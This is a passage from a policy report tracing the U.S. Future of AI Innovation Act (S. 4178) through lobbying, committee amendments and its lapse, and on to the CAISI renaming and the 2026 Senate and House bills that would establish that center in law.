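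| Anthropic, Google | Signed the October letter | Not found |
| Future of Life Institute | Signed the July and November letters; wanted changes | Not found |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | None found | Named the bill |

SIIA's lobbying and public advocacy match most closely. Christopher Mohr signed both its lobbying report and its October 29 letter to Congress, and Paul Lekas, a lobbyist named in the report, gave the July statement endorsing the bill. The evidence of IBM's support is less direct, because its signatures show support only for authorizing the institute, not for the rest of S. 4178.

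Americans for Responsible Innovation did more than most to build public support for the institute, but its third-quarter report does not reflect that work. Timing may be part of the reason, since its July letter cited no bill and its October letter, which cited two, came in the next quarter. Microsoft's entry on "Authorization and Funding" for the institute closely matches the requests in the joint letters.

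The Chamber is the only organisation known to have named S. 4178 for which a search found no public position. It signed none of the three letters, so whether it supported or opposed the bill is unknown.

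## What became of the bill?

The Senate Commerce Committee approved S. 4178 on July 31, 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it. The bill and its House counterpart, H.R. 9497, lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. The AI Safety Institute continued under a new name without a statute authorizing it, and lawmakers in both chambers tried again to pass one in 2026.

### From introduction to the committee vote

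Cantwell introduced the bill on April 18, 2024, and the Senate referred it to the committee she chaired. Five senators later joined the four original sponsors. The U.S. Senate's final list of sponsors had four Republicans, four Democrats and one independent. It included Chuck Schumer, who as majority leader largely decided which bills reached the floor.

The committee was slow to take up the bill. It pulled S. 4178 from a May markup, a session at which a committee amends bills and votes on them, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024), published the day before the July vote, attributed repeated delays to policy and scheduling conflicts. Cantwell and Cruz were still negotiating over which bills to consider, and Cruz had filed dozens of amendments.

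One amendment would have replaced S. 4178 entirely. It called for a 10-year moratorium on regulations found in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the White House's AI Bill of Rights or similar documents. Congress would have had to approve every major AI rule from the Commerce Department. The amendment would also have banned federal agencies from promoting certain ideas about race and sex, and a version of that ban ended up in the bill.

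The Senate Commerce Committee approved S. 4178 by voice vote on July 31, according to its *Executive Session* (2024), so there is no tally of who supported it. The CREATE AI Act went to a roll call at the same session and passed 19 to 7.

DLA Piper reported that most of the Republican amendments to the day's AI bills failed, largely along party lines. Cruz tried unsuccessfully to remove the section of S. 4178 establishing the institute. He also failed to get a measure adopted that would have barred the president from regulating AI without explicit authorization from Congress.

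### What the substitute changed

Cantwell and Young wrote a substitute for the bill she had introduced, and the committee voted on that version. The substitute, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2024), gave NIST 90 days instead of a year to set up the institute. It also cut the institute's listed functions from 20 to seven.

The substitute kept only one part of the original mission, which was to develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. The tasks it dropped included tracking incidents in which AI had caused harm, evaluating the downstream effects of foundation models, writing guidelines on privacy and dataset documentation, helping federal agencies adopt AI, and promoting innovation in the industry.

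The original bill would have had the institute extend NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI and adapt it for particular sectors. The new list of functions did not mention the framework, so Cruz's warning that the institute would turn it into a regulatory standard applied more to the original bill than to the text before the committee.

The revised bill would have given NIST and the Energy Department a year to set up the testbed programme, instead of 180 days, and added a provision ending the programme after seven years. The agencies would also have had to consider how their tests applied to AI models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because such models could help someone create a pandemic or a biological weapon.

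Prize competitions, which the original bill had made mandatory, became optional in the text the committee approved.

In the lobbying reports, the Chamber of Commerce named S. 4178 for a quarter that ended before the committee adopted the substitute. IBM and SIIA named it for the quarter in which the text changed, and neither specified a version.

### What the committee added

The text the U.S. Senate printed in December contains at least four provisions that were not in the substitute Cantwell and Young filed.

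Cruz was responsible for one of them, the ban on promoting certain ideas. Within seven days of enactment, the White House science office would have had to issue a directive forbidding agency policies that encouraged any of 13 concepts. Nine were general statements about race and sex, such as the idea that the United States is fundamentally racist. The other four concerned AI. For instance, agencies could not have recommended that developers assess whether their systems affected different groups unequally.

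A second addition covered fellows, contractors and consultants who worked for an agency but were not federal employees. Before they worked on AI under the act, they and the agency head would have had to certify that these workers would not perform inherently governmental functions. Inspectors general would have audited the arrangement every year and reported who was paying the workers. Cruz had complained that AI companies were placing former employees in government, so this provision was probably his too, but no record found identifies its author.

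Sources disagree on how many of his amendments succeeded. MeriTalk reported that at least one did, while *Senate Commerce Committee advances*, an item in the AI newsletter Transformer, said "several" did.

The third addition was the foundation to raise private money for NIST. It would have had 11 voting directors, and NIST could have given it between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year. The idea came from a separate bill that Chris Coons, Young, Hickenlooper and Deb Fischer introduced on July 8 (U.S. Senate, 2024). Young and Hickenlooper sponsored both bills, but that does not show who proposed adding the foundation to S. 4178.

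The fourth provision would have barred organisations controlled or influenced by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea from using the institute's resources. Its author is unknown. Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, filed amendments, according to another U.S. Senate document, but it is unclear whether the committee adopted any.

The printed text still needed editing. It had two tables of contents, one of them partial, and it ordered a study of prize competitions under section 5108, although the section the bill created was numbered 5107.

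### The year-end attempt

After the committee vote, Axios reported in *Senate Commerce approves AI and telecom bills* (2024) that the Senate could act on the bills when it returned in September. But the law firm Mintz, in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), thought it unlikely that any of them would pass on their own in an election year. Mintz guessed that Schumer planned to attach AI provisions to legislation that Congress had to pass before the end of the year. DLA Piper, another law firm, named the annual defence act as a possible choice.

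The joint letters of October and November continued to press for the bill, but Congress did not enact it through any year-end law. No source found explains why, or reports that a senator blocked the bill or that negotiators removed it from the defence act.

Cantwell did not report the bill to the full Senate until December 18, almost five months after the committee vote. The Congressional Record (2024) lists it with two other bills from her committee, one on AI accountability and one on identifying red snapper. According to a U.S. Senate record of the bill's actions, she filed no written report, so no committee document explained the amendments. The Senate placed S. 4178 on its calendar as No. 725, which made it eligible for a floor vote, but the Congress had only about two weeks left.

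Lack of time and the November election probably both hurt the bill. With so few days remaining, its sponsors would have needed either unanimous consent, which any senator can refuse, or a place in a larger bill. Donald Trump had won the presidency on a platform that promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and the Republicans had won the Senate, which put Cruz in line to chair the Commerce Committee. Republicans who disliked the institute therefore had good reason to wait. Both explanations are inferences, however, and four Republicans were sponsoring the bill.

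H.R. 9497 got no further than a committee either, as far as the evidence shows. *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (Hendrix, 2024) reports that the committee considered nine AI bills on September 11. H.R. 9497 was probably one of them, since the coalition that wrote to Congress in November listed it among the bills that had cleared committee. It had not become law when the Congress ended, so supporters of a federal AI center had to start again in both chambers.

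### From AISI to CAISI

In the summer of 2024, MeriTalk warned that the institute might not outlast the year unless Congress authorized it. The institute survived, but the new administration changed its purpose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change from AISI to CAISI in June 2025.

Lutnick wanted CAISI to be the industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI systems. He wanted it to focus on demonstrable risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and to look for vulnerabilities in AI systems from rival countries. It was also meant to defend American companies against burdensome foreign regulation, which had been one of Cruz's concerns in 2024. Agreements with developers remained voluntary.

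### The 2026 Senate bill

The four senators who first introduced S. 4178 brought it back on February 26, 2026, with Young as the lead sponsor. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3952, closely follows the committee's version of the old bill. It adopts the name CAISI but otherwise keeps the center's mission word for word. It also keeps the seven functions from the 2024 substitute, with small changes, and adds ten.

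Several of the new functions match the administration's interest in security. The center would examine ways to protect AI systems from cyberattacks and to prevent their use in developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. It would also study weak points in the supply of chips and other hardware, and provide a toolkit for responding to cybersecurity incidents. Other functions go well beyond testing, such as keeping a list of occupations whose workers need AI training and studying how the government could use AI against fraud.

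| | S. 4178 as introduced | S. 4178 as approved in committee | S. 3952 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the office | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Deadline to establish it | One year | 90 days | 90 days |
| Functions listed | 20 | 7 | 17 |
| Kind of AI development its guidance would promote | "Safe" | "Reliable and secure" | "Secure" |
| Red-teaming | Could include it in its own evaluations | Would support it | Would support it |
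| Help for federal agencies | Best practices and assistance in adopting AI | Best practices | Best practices and resources for their own evaluations |

Cantwell and Young moved the wording on guidance away from "safe" in the substitute, before Trump's election and nearly a year before Lutnick removed "Safety" from the office's name. They may have wanted to win over Republicans, but neither senator is known to have explained the change.

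S. 3952 would give agencies some of the direct help that the Future of Life Institute liked in H.R. 9497. But the center would still support red-teaming rather than conduct it, an approach the institute criticized in the 2024 bills.

S. 3952 keeps the section the committee added in 2024 on certifying and auditing fellows. Its table of contents no longer lists two other 2024 additions, the NIST foundation and Cruz's ban on promoting certain ideas. The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chairs, and no later action on it was found.

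### Obernolte's bill in the House

The House has moved further. On June 25, 2026, its Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish CAISI in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would rename the office again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping its initials.

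Money was the main unresolved issue. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, while Congress had appropriated at most $10 million for 2026. Obernolte himself called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He withdrew that amendment and another that would have lifted the limit on how many technical experts the center could hire. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, also favoured more money but wanted to settle the amount later to avoid endangering the bill.

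The committee approved several related bills the same day. They would direct NIST to support research on the origin of digital content, run a voluntary programme to track AI flaws, and write guidelines for making federal data easier to use in AI training. S. 4178 had combined similar work, so an organisation interested in only one of these subjects can now lobby on a narrower bill.

Obernolte was also working on a broader draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would combine a statute for CAISI with safety rules for the most advanced models and would override many state AI laws. Companies that supported S. 4178 partly to avoid state regulation, as SIIA did, would get much more from this draft than from the 2024 bill. No floor vote on Obernolte's CAISI bill was found.

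### Cantwell's framework

Cantwell, now the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has proposed going beyond voluntary standards. On October 7, 2026, she published a six-point framework under which NIST would set safety standards for the most advanced models. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), the government and outside groups would test these models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers met the standards.

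Developers would also have to disclose risks publicly and report safety incidents, including cases where a model improved itself unsafely. A committee aide said penalties could be civil or criminal, depending on the violation. The framework has no legislative text, and the aide said it might lead to more than one bill.

Her framework would have NIST write standards that companies must meet, which makes Cruz's 2024 prediction that voluntary standards would lead to regulation look better than it did at the time. But those duties would need a new law, and S. 4178 never passed, so it cannot have led to them. Roll Call attributed her change in approach to a sharp increase in safety concerns over the preceding months.

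Cruz also said he would like "independent judges" to have a role in AI safety, and that a federal standard should deal with the patchwork of state laws. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was preparing his own AI bill without Cantwell's involvement.

### Lobbying reports from 2026

Anthropic reported $1.56 million in lobbying expenses for the first quarter of 2026, about seven times its total for the third quarter of 2024. It listed AI legislation and standards in general terms and did not name S. 3952. The omission is weak evidence about the company's interest in the bill, because the bill was less than five weeks old when the quarter ended and the general wording could cover it.

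A search found no 2026 report that named S. 3952. Reports for the second and third quarters, due in July and October, would be more likely to mention it. A search for this lobbying would also need to cover Obernolte's bill and both versions of the center's name, because a filer who wrote only "CAISI" could have meant either chamber's bill.
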